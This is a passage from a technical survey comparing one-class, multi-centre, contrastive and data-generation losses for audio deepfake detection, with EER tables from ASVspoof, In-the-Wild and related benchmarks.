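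The result on 2021 DF was the lowest published at the time, though *Disentangled Global-Local Feature Learning with E-Branchformer for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) has since reported 1.85%. On 2021 LA the method did worse than XLS-R with AASIST, a two-class system that Kim and colleagues list at 0.82%, so better placement of the centre does not compensate for every other difference between systems.

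### A spoof term without a margin

OC-Softmax almost stops pushing a spoofed embedding away from the centre once it is well past the margin. Its push at 90 degrees from the centre is only about 2% of its push at 60. The cosine loss keeps pushing until the embedding is exactly opposite the centre, so it reaches its minimum only when every known attack lies at that single point. Its push is proportional to $\sin\theta$, which makes it strongest at 90 degrees and still half as strong at 150.

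When the scale factor $\alpha$ is very small, OC-Softmax turns into the cosine loss, apart from its weighting of the classes. This happens because $\log(1+e^{\alpha z})$ is then approximately $\log 2+\alpha z/2$, which is linear in $z$, so the margins only add a constant. A large scale factor allows OC-Softmax to leave known attacks spread out, which the cosine loss cannot do.

This fits poorly with the purpose of one-class learning, which is to keep spoofed speech out of the bona fide region without gathering it into a region of its own. Kim and colleagues reject binary classification because it assumes all fake speech has a similar distribution, yet their own loss is lowest when all known fake speech is in one place. Their method finds the centre and scores recordings in a one-class way, but its spoof term is closer to AM-Softmax with opposite weight vectors.

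The practical harm may be small. Removing the margins worsened the result on 2021 DF by only 0.04 points. The network may also never have come near the minimum, because Kim and colleagues used a very low learning rate and stopped training once the development error had not improved seven times in a row. In their t-SNE plot, bona fide speech forms one cluster, but such a plot cannot show whether the attacks had gathered at the opposite pole.

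*Learning Tight Rejection Boundaries without Negatives for Strict One-Class Audio Deepfake Detection* argues that training on spoofed examples biases the boundary towards artefacts already seen, however the loss treats them. On that view, calculating the centre without spoofed speech removes only part of the problem.

### Pairs of bona fide recordings

*Enhancing Audio Deepfake Detection by Improving Representation Similarity of Bonafide Speech* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) combines two losses that contract the bona fide class and disperse the spoofed one. Bona fide-Pair Learning brings together the embeddings of paired, augmented bona fide recordings, which makes the class more compact without a centre. Extended One-Class Softmax keeps a centre and margins, and updates the centre with Adam, which Zhang and colleagues had used only for the network. The combination improved detection on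 ASVspoof data across a range of attacks.

A centre loss is computed separately for a recording and its noisy copy, so it can be low for the first and high for the second. A pair loss directly penalises the difference between their embeddings, which should make the network less sensitive to whatever the augmentation changed. If the augmentation resembles the noise or compression found in use, genuine speech should then stay closer to the centre under those conditions.

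### The case against a single centre

A single centre, however it is found, requires the embeddings of all genuine speech to point in roughly the same direction. *SAMO* challenges this requirement. People differ in timbre and manner of speaking, so their recordings tend to form separate clusters, and an unseen attack may lie between the clusters.

Suppose the recordings of two speakers lie within 20 degrees of their own averages, and the averages are 60 degrees apart. A single region centred on the midpoint has to extend 50 degrees to contain both speakers' recordings. An attack at the midpoint would get a cosine of 1, higher than any genuine recording from either speaker. With one centre per speaker, the same attack would be 30 degrees from the nearer centre. The detector would reject it because its cosine of 0.87 is below the 0.94 that marks the edge of each cluster.

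This example assumes that the embeddings stay fixed, but training with a single centre pulls the two clusters together and may also pull in whatever lay between them. The network could avoid this by learning a property that the speakers share and the attack lacks. Whether it does so for an attack absent from training has to be tested.

Each additional centre also adds a region in which the detector accepts recordings, including any synthetic ones that fall there. Speaker identity is a particularly risky basis for these regions because voice cloning copies it. If the embedding represented little except the speaker, a good clone would fall close to its target's genuine recordings.

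*Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (2026) deals with marking the spoofed segments of a recording and grouping them by synthesis method. It notes that one bona fide centre may not be enough when a recording contains several genuine speakers, and leaves using a separate centre for each speaker to future work.

### SAMO: a centre for each speaker

SAMO stands for speaker attractor multi-center one-class learning. An attractor is the average embedding of one training speaker's bona fide recordings, and 2019 LA has 20 training speakers. The loss has the same form as OC-Softmax but replaces the cosine to the single centre with

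$$d_i=\begin{cases}\hat w_{s_i}\cdot\hat x_i & \text{if recording } i \text{ is bona fide}\\ \max_s\,(\hat w_s\cdot\hat x_i) & \text{if recording } i \text{ is spoofed}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat w_s$ is the attractor of speaker $s$ and $s_i$ is the speaker of recording $i$. Training pulls a bona fide recording towards its own speaker's attractor and pushes a spoofed one away from whichever attractor is nearest.

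The published margins are 0.7 for bona fide speech and 0 for spoofed speech, with a scale factor of 20. Suppose a spoofed recording has cosines of 0.10, 0.35 and −0.20 to three attractors. The loss uses only the largest, 0.35, and equals $\log(1+e^{20\times0.35})$, or 7.0. A bona fide recording with a cosine of 0.6 to its own speaker's attractor and 0.8 to another speaker's has a loss of 2.1, even though the second cosine exceeds the 0.7 margin.

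A spoofed recording must be at least 90 degrees from every attractor to satisfy the margin. If the 20 attractors were all perpendicular to one another, only about one direction in a million would qualify, compared with half of all directions for a single centre. The loss therefore confines the known attacks more tightly as the speakers spread out, which again conflicts with leaving those attacks free. In a t-SNE plot of three training speakers, however, the bona fide recordings form neighbouring clusters in one small area, so the real attractors are probably much less than 90 degrees apart.

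The attractors stay fixed for several epochs at a time. Moving them changes the direction in which the loss pushes every spoofed recording, and frequent updates made the loss hard to reduce. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Start with attractors that are perpendicular to one another, each a vector with a single non-zero component.
2. Train the network on the loss without changing the attractors.
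3. Every three epochs, replace each attractor with the average of its speaker's current bona fide embeddings.

Adaptive Centroid Shift can update its centre at every batch because the running average makes each change tiny.

At test time the speakers are new. If a speaker has enrolled, meaning the system holds known genuine recordings of that person, the score is the cosine between the test recording and the average of those recordings. Otherwise, the score is the highest cosine between the test recording and any of the 20 training attractors.

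The experiments used AASIST and the part of the 2019 LA evaluation set whose speakers had enrolment recordings. This part contains 5,370 bona fide utterances and all 63,882 spoofed ones. Each result is the average of three runs with different random seeds.

| Training loss | Average EER | Best EER |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.74% | 1.25% |
| OC-Softmax | 1.25% | 1.17% |
| SAMO, without enrolment | 1.09% | 0.91% |
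| SAMO, with enrolment | 1.08% | 0.88% |

The repeated runs make this better evidence than most comparisons of losses. They also show that a single run is weak evidence, since the best softmax run equalled the average for OC-Softmax. The gain from one centre to twenty without enrolment is 0.16 points, or about nine bona fide utterances, which is smaller than the 0.49-point difference between the best and average softmax runs.

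SAMO also used different margins from the OC-Softmax baseline, 0.7 and 0 instead of 0.5 and −0.2. Both pairs leave a gap of 0.7 between the classes, but their different positions could account for part of a gain this small.

Enrolment, which compares a recording with its own speaker's genuine speech instead of speech from 20 other speakers, made almost no difference. If similarity to the speaker were important, enrolment should have helped. This suggests that the attractors mostly represent properties common to genuine speech.

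The schedule for updating the attractors mattered more than the step from one centre to many:

| Attractor updates | EER without enrolment |
|---|---|
| Never | 47.93% |
| Once, at the start of the second epoch | 1.54% |
| Every epoch | 1.33% |
| Every three epochs | 1.09% |
| Every ten epochs | 2.36% |

With attractors that never move, the detector performs close to chance. Fixed attractors require the network to map each speaker to an arbitrary direction unrelated to the speech. Of the update schedules tested, only updating every three epochs gave a lower average error than OC-Softmax, which uses a single centre.

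### A test with 400 attractors

*SAMO* predicts a larger benefit with more training speakers. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* tests this independently on the much more varied speech of ASVspoof 5, using 400 attractors. The network was HM-Conformer, a Conformer variant, with LFCCs as input. The table gives EERs on the challenge's progress set, which entrants used for preliminary testing. All the SAMO scores use enrolment recordings.

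| Loss | Attractor updates | Bona fide speech pulled towards | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC-Softmax | every step | the single centre | 25.83% |
| SAMO | every epoch | its own speaker's attractor | 17.07% |
| SAMO | every three epochs | its own speaker's attractor | 21.64% |
| SAMO | every five epochs | its own speaker's attractor | 27.44% |
| SAMO | every epoch | the nearest attractor | 17.82% |
| SAMO | every three epochs | the nearest attractor | 18.17% |

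In its best configuration, SAMO made about a third fewer errors than OC-Softmax, a much larger gain than on 2019 LA. But it did worse with updates every five epochs, and the interval of three that worked best on 2019 LA was clearly worse here than updating every epoch, so anyone who adopts the method has to tune the interval again. The margins also differed. OC-Softmax used 0.9 and 0.2, and Arora and colleagues had already found that a bona fide margin as strict as 0.9 hurts on degraded speech.

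In the last two rows, the loss pulls each genuine recording towards the nearest attractor instead of its own speaker's. Scoring without enrolment also uses the nearest attractor. The XMUspeech team prefer this version because matching recordings to speakers may be too hard for an anti-spoofing network, and because it weakens the attractors' link to particular speakers. The change lowered the EER by 3.5 points with updates every three epochs, but raised it by 0.75 points with updates every epoch. If using the nearest attractor works as well, speaker identity contributes little beyond a way to create several centres.

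None of these systems matched the challenge's AASIST baseline, which used ordinary softmax and had an EER of 16.32%. Lengthening the baseline's input from four seconds to ten lowered its EER to 12.28%. The results show that several centres can work better than one on HM-Conformer, but they do not show that either one-class loss works better than a two-class loss, because the team did not train HM-Conformer with softmax.

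### QAMO: centres for speech quality

*SAMO* proposes extending its centres to other sources of variation, such as recording devices and codecs. Truong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *QAMO*, use speech quality, with one centre for high-quality and one for low-quality genuine speech. They point out that speaker labels are often unavailable or restricted for privacy, whereas a model can estimate quality automatically. The model predicts a mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating listeners would give a recording. Recordings that score 2.5 or more count as high quality.

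Nearly all of the speech in 2019 LA is high quality, so Truong and colleagues added noise and other distortions to 40% of the training data and labelled all of the altered recordings low quality. The two centres therefore mostly represent clean and artificially degraded speech. Real and synthetic speech differ in quality in existing datasets, and a detector that learned to treat poor quality as a sign of synthesis would reject genuine speech from a bad microphone. A separate centre plausibly reduces this risk by letting low-quality genuine speech cluster apart from clean speech.

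The main loss follows SAMO in pulling genuine speech towards the centre for its quality level and pushing spoofed speech away from the nearer of the two centres. It uses the original OC-Softmax margins of 0.9 and 0.2. Unlike SAMO's attractors, the centres are learned vectors. A second loss, AM-Softmax between the two centres, trains the network to distinguish the quality levels. It applies only to genuine recordings, with a scale factor of 20, a margin of 0.4 and a weight of 0.1 in the total loss.

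### Why the centres merge without the classification term

The main loss does not reward distance between the centres. If the two coincide, the quality label has no effect and the loss reduces exactly to OC-Softmax, which the network can satisfy with a single cluster. Keeping them apart makes the task harder, because the network then has to keep spoofed speech out of two regions and preserve information about quality.

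The classification term penalises merging the centres. When the centres coincide, every bona fide recording has the same cosine to both, and the classification loss is $\log(1+e^{20\times0.4})=8.0$, which adds 0.8 to the total after weighting. A recording exactly at its own centre reaches the margin of 0.4 only if its cosine to the other centre is 0.6 or less, so the centres must be at least 53 degrees apart.

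Truong and colleagues trained a version without the term and plotted its embeddings of In-the-Wild speech with UMAP, a projection similar in purpose to t-SNE. The centres had collapsed towards one point, and genuine speech of different quality overlapped heavily. With the term, the two quality levels separated and lined up with their centres. Truong and colleagues suggest that SAMO's attractors could collapse in the same way, since its loss does not train the network to distinguish speakers.

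### Scoring with two centres

QAMO can score a recording without knowing its quality. One option is SAMO's rule, which takes the higher of the two cosines. The other, which Truong and colleagues prefer, is an equally weighted average:

$$\text{score}=\tfrac12\left(\hat w_{\text{low}}\cdot\hat x+\hat w_{\text{high}}\cdot\hat x\right)=\left(\frac{\hat w_{\text{low}}+\hat w_{\text{high}}}{2}\right)\cdot\hat x$$

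As the right-hand side shows, averaging the cosines ranks recordings in the same order as the cosine to a single centre halfway between the two. If the centres are 60 degrees apart, a recording at the midpoint scores 0.87, while one at either centre scores 0.75. An attack midway between the clusters would therefore get the highest possible score, which is what using several centres was supposed to prevent.

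Averaging the two cosines still worked better than taking the higher one, which raised the EER from 1.54% to 2.29% on 2021 DF and from 5.09% to 6.31% on In-the-Wild. Since averaging is equivalent to using a single centre for the final decision, the benefit of having two must come from how they shape the embeddings during training.

### The comparison of losses

Truong and colleagues trained two networks with XLS-R front-ends on 2019 LA, using weighted cross-entropy, OC-Softmax and QAMO. Published results for cross-entropy often come from separate models with augmentation chosen for each test set, so they also retrained both networks with a single augmentation setting for all test sets. The fourth test set is part of Fake-or-Real, another collection of genuine and synthetic speech. All figures are EERs.

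| System | Loss | 2021 LA | 2021 DF | In-the-Wild | Fake-or-Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLSR-Nes2NetX | Cross-entropy, published | 2.00% | 1.78% | 6.60% | 6.31% |
| XLSR-Nes2NetX | Cross-entropy, retrained | 3.9% | 2.76% | 9.76% | 10.12% |
| XLSR-Nes2NetX | OC-Softmax | 3.36% | 2.29% | 8.23% | 3.97% |
| XLSR-Nes2NetX | QAMO | 2.29% | 1.61% | 8.9% | 4.94% |
| XLSR-Conformer-TCM | Cross-entropy, published | 1.03% | 2.06% | 7.79% | 10.68% |
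| XLSR-Conformer-TCM | Cross-entropy, retrained | 1.37% | 2.39% | 7.13% | 5.70% |
| XLSR-Conformer-TCM | OC-Softmax | 1.75% | 1.89% | 6.72% | 5.65% |
| XLSR-Conformer-TCM | QAMO | 2.56% | 1.54% | 5.09% | 3.41% |
| XLSR-Conformer | Cross-entropy, published | 0.97% | 2.58% | 8.42% | – |
| XLSR-Mamba | Cross-entropy, published | 0.93% | 1.88% | 6.70% | 6.71% |
| XLSR-Conformer-NACL | Cross-entropy, published | 0.89% | 1.88% | 6.60% | – |
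| Adaptive Centroid Shift | Cosine loss, published | 1.30% | 2.19% | – | – |

OC-Softmax beat the retrained cross-entropy in seven of eight matched comparisons, all except 2021 LA with XLSR-Conformer-TCM. This is the broadest support here for a one-class loss with a modern front-end, though the gains range from 0.05 points to more than 6. The largest gains are on XLSR-Nes2NetX, which Truong and colleagues trained with the other network's settings. Its retrained cross-entropy version did much worse than the published one on every test set, so those settings may have weakened the baseline. OC-Softmax beat the published cross-entropy figures in only four of the eight comparisons.

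Adding the second centre gives a less consistent improvement. QAMO beat OC-Softmax in five of eight comparisons. It lost on In-the-Wild and Fake-or-Real with XLSR-Nes2NetX, and on 2021 LA with XLSR-Conformer-TCM, where its EER of 2.56% was nearly twice that of cross-entropy. The last result does not fit the quality explanation well, because 2021 LA consists of telephone speech, where a low-quality centre should help, although the second centre did help on that set with XLSR-Nes2NetX.

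Truong and colleagues also removed or added parts of the method on XLSR-Conformer-TCM:

| Version | 2021 DF | In-the-Wild | Fake-or-Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.39% | 7.13% | 5.70% |
| Cross-entropy and quality classification | 1.72% | 7.18% | 7.55% |
| OC-Softmax | 1.89% | 6.72% | 5.65% |
| QAMO without quality classification | 2.17% | 6.47% | 2.78% |
| QAMO scored by the higher cosine | 2.29% | 6.31% | 5.16% |
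| QAMO | 1.54% | 5.09% | 3.41% |

Adding quality classification alone to cross-entropy lowered the EER on 2021 DF from 2.39% to 1.72%, which is much of the gain on that set. It did not help on the other two sets, so the low error on In-the-Wild seems to require both quality classification and the one-class loss.

The Fake-or-Real results hint at how noisy these figures are. QAMO without the classification term had the lowest error there, 2.78%, compared with 5.65% for OC-Softmax. But if the two centres merge, these are nearly the same loss. Either the centres stayed far enough apart to matter, or two runs of almost the same method can differ by nearly three percentage points, which is more than the gap between QAMO and OC-Softmax on any test set in the larger table. Truong and colleagues give only one figure per setting, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

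### How many centres

SAMO used 20 centres, the XMUspeech team 400 and QAMO two, but none of these experiments varied only the number of centres. *Optimal Transport-Guided Source-Free Adaptation for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) makes that comparison for face anti-spoofing, which detects photographs, videos and masks held up to a camera. On an unfamiliar type of attack, the average of the two error rates was 9.40% with one centre, 6.33% with five, 5.21% with ten, 5.07% with thirty and 5.20% with fifty, so most of the benefit came from the first few centres. Speech may behave differently, and extra centres do not always help. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) reports that, with fixed embeddings and fitting on bona fide samples only, eight centres separated the classes less well than a single Gaussian distribution.

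## Pushing spoofed speech outwards: pairs, dispersion and artificial attacks

A loss can act on spoofed speech only if it is in the training set, however many centres the loss uses, so it does not penalise a network that would place an unseen attack near a centre. Researchers have tried to address this by comparing recordings with one another, spreading the known attacks apart, and creating artificial attacks.

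### Triplet and contrastive losses

A *triplet loss* compares three recordings: an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ from the same class, and a negative $n$ from the other class. It requires the negative to be farther from the anchor than the positive is, by a margin $m$:

$$L=\max\left(0,\lVert a-p\rVert^2-\lVert a-n\rVert^2+m\right)$$

With a squared distance of 1.0 to the positive, 1.5 to the negative, and a margin of 1, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero when the squared distance to the negative grows to 2.0. The survey by Li and colleagues omits the maximum from the formula. The margin is then only a constant, and once the negatives are farther away than the positives, a network can lower the loss indefinitely by lengthening its embeddings.

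Triplet training is sensitive to the choice of triplets. The 2019 LA training set offers about 150 billion triplets with a bona fide anchor, but most of them soon have zero loss and contribute no gradient. The embeddings can also collapse to a single point. Each triplet then has a loss of $m$, but all the distances are zero and so is the gradient, so training can get stuck.

A *supervised contrastive loss* compares an anchor with every other recording in the batch. If $P$ is the set of other recordings from the anchor's class, the loss for anchor $x_i$ is

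$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{e^{\cos(x_i,x_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{\cos(x_i,x_k)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ divides the cosine similarities, whereas a scale factor multiplies them, so the common value of 0.07 corresponds to a scale of about 14. The negatives closest to the anchor dominate the sum. For an anchor with one positive at a cosine of 0.9 and eight negatives at 0.2, the loss is 0.0004. Moving one negative to 0.85 raises it to 0.40.

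If spoofed recordings also serve as anchors, both losses pull known attacks towards each other, as AM-Softmax does. Only bona fide anchors avoid this.

### Prototypical loss

Pal, Raikar and colleagues tried a third kind of comparison in *Synthetic Speech Detection Using Meta-Learning with Prototypical Loss* (2022). Each training step draws 20 random "support" recordings from each class and averages their embeddings into a prototype for the class. It then classifies 20 further "query" recordings per class by their distance to the two prototypes. For a query $x$, the loss is

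$$L=\log\left(1+e^{\lVert x-p_{\text{true}}\rVert^2-\lVert x-p_{\text{other}}\rVert^2}\right)$$

Expanding the squares shows how close this is to an ordinary loss:

$$\lVert x-p_{\text{true}}\rVert^2-\lVert x-p_{\text{other}}\rVert^2=2(p_{\text{other}}-p_{\text{true}})\cdot x+\lVert p_{\text{true}}\rVert^2-\lVert p_{\text{other}}\rVert^2$$

With two classes, prototypical loss is therefore softmax cross-entropy whose weight vectors are twice the prototypes, plus a constant. For given prototypes, it ignores the same perpendicular spread that softmax does. But its weight vectors come from averaging the embeddings of a few recordings, redrawn at every step. This discourages widely scattered embeddings, because they make the averages unreliable.

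Pal and colleagues chose the method because it is meant to imitate encountering unfamiliar data. But the support and query recordings are both drawn at random from the same six attacks, so no attack is new. Wang and Hansen's meta-learning term went further by using a query set that contained only one attack.

The experiments used LFCC features and a 34-layer ResNet variant trained on 2019 LA. For 2021 LA, Pal and colleagues used a lighter version of the network. For the results in the last column, they also trained on copies of the training data compressed with two telephone codecs.

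| Loss | 2019 LA (EER) | 2021 LA (EER) | 2021 LA, codecs in training (EER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.44% | – | – |
| AM-Softmax | 3.11% | – | – |
| Contrastive | 3.03% | – | – |
| Prototypical | 2.71% | 10.39% | 9.21% |
| OC-Softmax | 2.00% | 9.81% | 9.54% |

On 2019 LA, prototypical loss beat softmax and AM-Softmax but made about a third more errors than OC-Softmax. When training included codecs, it beat OC-Softmax on 2021 LA by a third of a percentage point. Changing the network had a larger effect than changing the loss in most of these comparisons. With the lighter version of the network, the prototypical EER on 2019 LA rose from 2.71% to 4.80%. In a t-SNE plot, some recordings from A17, which was also the hardest attack for OC-Softmax, still overlapped with genuine speech.

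Evidence on triplet loss is weaker. Pal and colleagues quote earlier results of 5.15% for triplet loss and 5.64% for contrastive loss, both on another network. The survey lists a 2023 system that combined triplet loss with cross-entropy and an adversarial loss and reached 0.63% on 2019 LA, but 24.50% on In-the-Wild. That system's results don't isolate the effect of triplet loss, and its In-the-Wild figure is several times higher than current detectors achieve.

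### Spreading the known attacks apart

Comparing recordings can still leave all the known attacks in one cluster. A *dispersion loss* penalises spoofed embeddings for being close to each other. According to Li and colleagues, Ren and colleagues added one to OC-Softmax in 2023, reasoning that if known attacks cover the space for spoofed speech, unknown attacks are more likely to fall there too.

The survey gives no formula for it. The simplest term with this effect is the average cosine between the $M$ spoofed embeddings in a batch, each divided by its length:

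$$L_{\text{disp}}=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\hat x_i\cdot\hat x_j=\frac{\left\lVert\sum_i\hat x_i\right\rVert^2-M}{M(M-1)}$$

The average cosine between pairs of embeddings is lowest when the embeddings sum to zero. Two tight clusters in opposite directions sum to zero, so the network could minimise this term while leaving almost all of the space empty. Replacing the average with $\log$ of the average of $e^{10\cos}$ penalises close pairs much more heavily. The new term is about 9.3 for two opposite clusters and 0 if all the embeddings are perpendicular to one another.

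Even a perfect dispersion term could not cover the sphere. In 256 dimensions, if the embeddings of all 22,800 spoofed training recordings in 2019 LA pointed in different directions, fewer than one in a trillion directions would be within 60 degrees of any of them. Dispersion can help only if new attacks vary along the same few directions as the known ones. The network can also spread the embeddings by speaker or wording, which lowers the loss without representing anything new about synthesis.

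Kim and colleagues also aimed to disperse fake speech with their 2025 pair-learning method, but its margin pushes fakes away from genuine speech without necessarily separating the fakes from each other.

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection via Hierarchical Structure Learning and Feature Whitening*, instead give each class several learned prototypes and pull each recording towards the nearest one of its own class. Different kinds of attack can then keep separate places. The embeddings lie inside a ball with hyperbolic geometry, where the distance between $u$ and $v$ is

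$$d(u,v)=\operatorname{arcosh}\left(1+\frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

Distances grow rapidly towards the edge. Two perpendicular embeddings of length 0.1 are 0.28 apart, and two of length 0.9 are 5.2 apart, which is 18 times as far, although the ordinary distance is only nine times as large. This leaves room near the edge for many groups. A further loss arranges the prototypes into a tree, using triplets chosen without regard to class. Yang and colleagues report lower EERs than earlier methods on 2019 LA, both 2021 sets and In-the-Wild. The system also suppresses features that change with recording conditions, so these results do not show how much the extra prototypes helped.

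### Mixing spoofed embeddings

Another option is to create spoofed examples that no synthesiser produced. *BreathNet* does this by averaging the embeddings of every pair of spoofed recordings in a batch. Its *contrast loss* pushes both the originals and the mixtures away from the bona fide centre $c$:

$$L_{\text{contrast}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{l}\frac{1+\cos(z_l,c)}{2}+\operatorname*{mean}_{n<m}\frac{1+\cos\left(\frac{z_n+z_m}{2},c\right)}{2}$$

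Here $z_l$, $z_n$ and $z_m$ are spoofed embeddings. In a small example, embeddings have four components. The first points towards the bona fide centre, the second responds to a trace left by attack A, the third to a trace left by attack B, and the fourth to a trace that neither attack leaves.

| | Towards centre | Trace of A | Trace of B | Other trace | Cosine to centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
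| Attack A | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Attack B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Mixture | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.28 |

The mixture is a new negative, since neither attack leaves both traces. It is slightly harder than either attack, at 74 degrees from the centre instead of 78, because averaging shortens the vector but leaves its component towards the centre unchanged. Its fourth component is still zero, because each component of a mixture lies halfway between those of the two attacks. Mixing can therefore fill the gaps between known attacks but cannot reach beyond them, so it gives no artificial counterpart to a synthesiser that leaves only the fourth trace.

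For parents of length 1 separated by an angle $\varphi$, at angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to the centre, the cosine of the mixture is

$$\frac{\cos\theta_1+\cos\theta_2}{2\cos(\varphi/2)}$$

If two attacks lie 80 degrees from the centre on opposite sides of it, their mixture points exactly at the centre. The loss for that pair is then at its maximum, even though both attacks are well separated from genuine speech. Beyond 90 degrees, mixtures of widely separated attacks lie farther from the centre than the attacks themselves. The mixing term therefore works against dispersion until the attacks have passed 90 degrees. The contrast loss also has no margin, so, like the cosine loss in Adaptive Centroid Shift, it reaches its minimum only when every attack is directly opposite the centre.

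*BreathNet* combines this with a center loss and a contrastive loss, both applied only to bona fide speech. The contrastive loss compares each of $n$ bona fide embeddings with the others and leaves spoofed speech out of the denominator. As printed, its minimum is $\log(n-1)$, which it reaches whenever each embedding has the same cosine with all the others, whether that cosine is 1 or 0, so it would not pull genuine speech together by itself. It presumably does so because the set also contains copies of the embeddings with slight random noise. If an embedding is nearly identical to its own copy, equal cosines require it to be nearly identical to the rest as well.

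The full system uses XLS-R, spectral features and a module that draws attention to breathing sounds, and trains on 2019 LA. Removing parts of the loss gave the following EERs:

| Version | 2019 LA | 2021 LA | 2021 DF | In-the-Wild | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.23% | 1.15% | 1.87% | 4.70% | 1.99% |
| Without the bona fide contrastive loss | 0.28% | 1.66% | 2.48% | 5.21% | 2.41% |
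| Without the center loss | 0.27% | 0.98% | 2.47% | 5.68% | 2.35% |
| Without the contrast loss | 0.31% | 1.02% | 3.56% | 8.13% | 3.26% |
| Without all three | 0.30% | 0.98% | 2.92% | 6.20% | 2.60% |

Gathering genuine speech without pushing spoofed speech away did worse than using none of these losses, with an average of 3.26% against 2.60%. This supports the outward push, but it doesn't show that the mixing helps, because no version keeps the push and drops only the mixtures. The loss weights were also chosen by comparing results on these same evaluation sets, so the full system's figures are optimistic. In-the-Wild results vary greatly with small design changes. Halving the width of the classifier's first recurrent layer raised the EER on that set from 4.70% to 11.10%.

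Trained on the ASVspoof 5 training set, *BreathNet* reached 4.94% on that benchmark, compared with 5.92% for the best earlier network it lists. These systems differ in features, architecture and loss, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one of these. The same problem affects comparisons with *Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection via Latent Space Refinement and Augmentation* (2025), which also alters embeddings to imitate new attacks and uses learned prototypes for the spoofed class. *BreathNet* lists that system's EER on In-the-Wild as 5.92%.

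### Vocoded copies of genuine speech

Artificial attacks can also be created as audio. A vocoder, the last stage of most synthesis systems, turns acoustic features into a waveform. Wang and Yamagishi (2023), in *Spoofed Training Data for Speech Spoofing Countermeasure Can Be Efficiently Created*, extracted acoustic features from genuine recordings, ran them through neural vocoders and labelled the output as spoofed. With four vocoders, they turned the 2,580 bona fide training utterances of 2019 LA into 10,320 spoofed ones without any text-to-speech system.

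Each copy has the same speaker, words and timing as its original, so a detector can't tell them apart by the length of the silences. The pairs also line up frame by frame. Wang and Yamagishi used this in a *contrastive feature loss*, which is the supervised contrastive loss with the cosine averaged over $N$ matching frames:

$$f(x,\tilde x)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\cos(x_n,\tilde x_n)}{\tau}$$

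A batch holds ten recordings: one genuine utterance, an altered version of it, and four vocoded copies of each of these two. The nearest negatives dominate a contrastive loss, and here they differ from the anchor mainly in the traces left by the vocoder. The loss treats the eight vocoded recordings as one class and pulls them together, so it does not push recordings from different vocoders apart.

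The detector used XLSR-53, a predecessor of XLS-R. All the versions below were trained with RawBoost, which adds noise and distortion to the waveform. Wang and Yamagishi averaged each EER over three random seeds. "Trimmed" sets have the silences removed.

| Test set | Standard attacks, cross-entropy | Standard attacks, contrastive added | Vocoded, cross-entropy | Vocoded, contrastive, unpaired | Vocoded, contrastive, paired |
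|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 LA | 0.22% | 0.21% | 3.46% | 2.63% | 2.21% |
| 2021 LA | 3.63% | 3.30% | 16.55% | 16.67% | 17.90% |
| 2021 DF | 3.65% | 4.12% | 9.60% | 6.92% | 5.04% |
| 2019 LA, trimmed | 9.16% | 9.00% | 6.09% | 4.48% | 3.79% |
| 2021 LA, trimmed | 21.18% | 26.98% | 19.37% | 15.05% | 14.57% |
| 2021 DF, trimmed | 13.64% | 16.85% | 14.29% | 8.17% | 7.78% |
| WaveFake | 26.37% | 24.62% | 6.87% | 4.03% | 2.50% |
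| In-the-Wild | 16.17% | 17.07% | 12.08% | 9.37% | 7.55% |
| All pooled | 13.12% | 13.68% | 13.13% | 13.15% | 11.27% |

The last three columns use the same recordings, so they isolate the effect of the loss from that of the data better than most experiments do, although the make-up of the batches also changed. Adding the contrastive loss without pairing lowered the EER on seven of the eight sets but left the pooled EER unchanged. The pooled EER applies one threshold to every set, so it also depends on whether scores are comparable across sets. Adding pairing then lowered the EER on seven sets again. With the standard attacks, where pairing is impossible, the contrastive loss lowered the EER on four sets and raised it on the other four.

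Training on vocoded data also made detection much harder on untrimmed 2021 LA, which contains telephone speech, and Wang and Yamagishi suggest adding codecs to the training data. The best detector also did worse on attacks that used autoregressive neural vocoders, which generate a waveform one sample at a time. The training data lacked these vocoders, but it also lacked traditional ones, on which the detector did well.

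The method also depended on the pre-trained front-end. When AASIST was trained from scratch on the same vocoded data with cross-entropy, its EER on 2019 LA was 39.79%, compared with 1.54% after training on the standard attacks. A small network may learn to recognise the particular vocoders and little else. The method also needed vocoders fine-tuned on the genuine recordings they were to copy. In tests without RawBoost, this fine-tuning cut the pooled EER from 39.95% to 16.35%.

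### Diffusion reconstruction with contrastive learning

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reconstruction towards Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, reconstructed both the genuine and the spoofed recordings of 2019 LA. They compared the vocoder HiFi-GAN, the neural audio codecs DAC and Encodec, and SemantiCodec, which uses a diffusion model to generate audio by starting from noise and removing it in steps. They labelled every reconstruction as spoofed because they expected that a detector able to tell a recording from its near-identical copy would handle easier cases too.

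The detector was AASIST behind a frozen XLS-R. Its main contrastive loss takes pairs of recordings at distance $D$:

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\begin{cases}D^2 & \text{if both are bona fide or both are spoofed}\\ \max(0,m-D)^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An "enhanced" term applies the same formula only to bona fide recordings and their reconstructions. A regularisation term then shrinks the variance of each of the $d$ components of the embedding, separately for the bona fide class and for everything else:

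$$L_{\text{reg}}=-\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\left(0,1-\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(x_j)+\delta}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant. The term is lowest when the variance is zero. The table gives the average EER over 2019 LA, In-the-Wild, WaveFake, and two collections of speech from diffusion models and neural codecs.

| Training | Average EER |
|---|---|
| Original data, cross-entropy | 15.79% |
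| With HiFi-GAN copies | 20.86% |
| With DAC copies | 21.92% |
| With Encodec copies | 14.25% |
| With diffusion copies | 12.22% |
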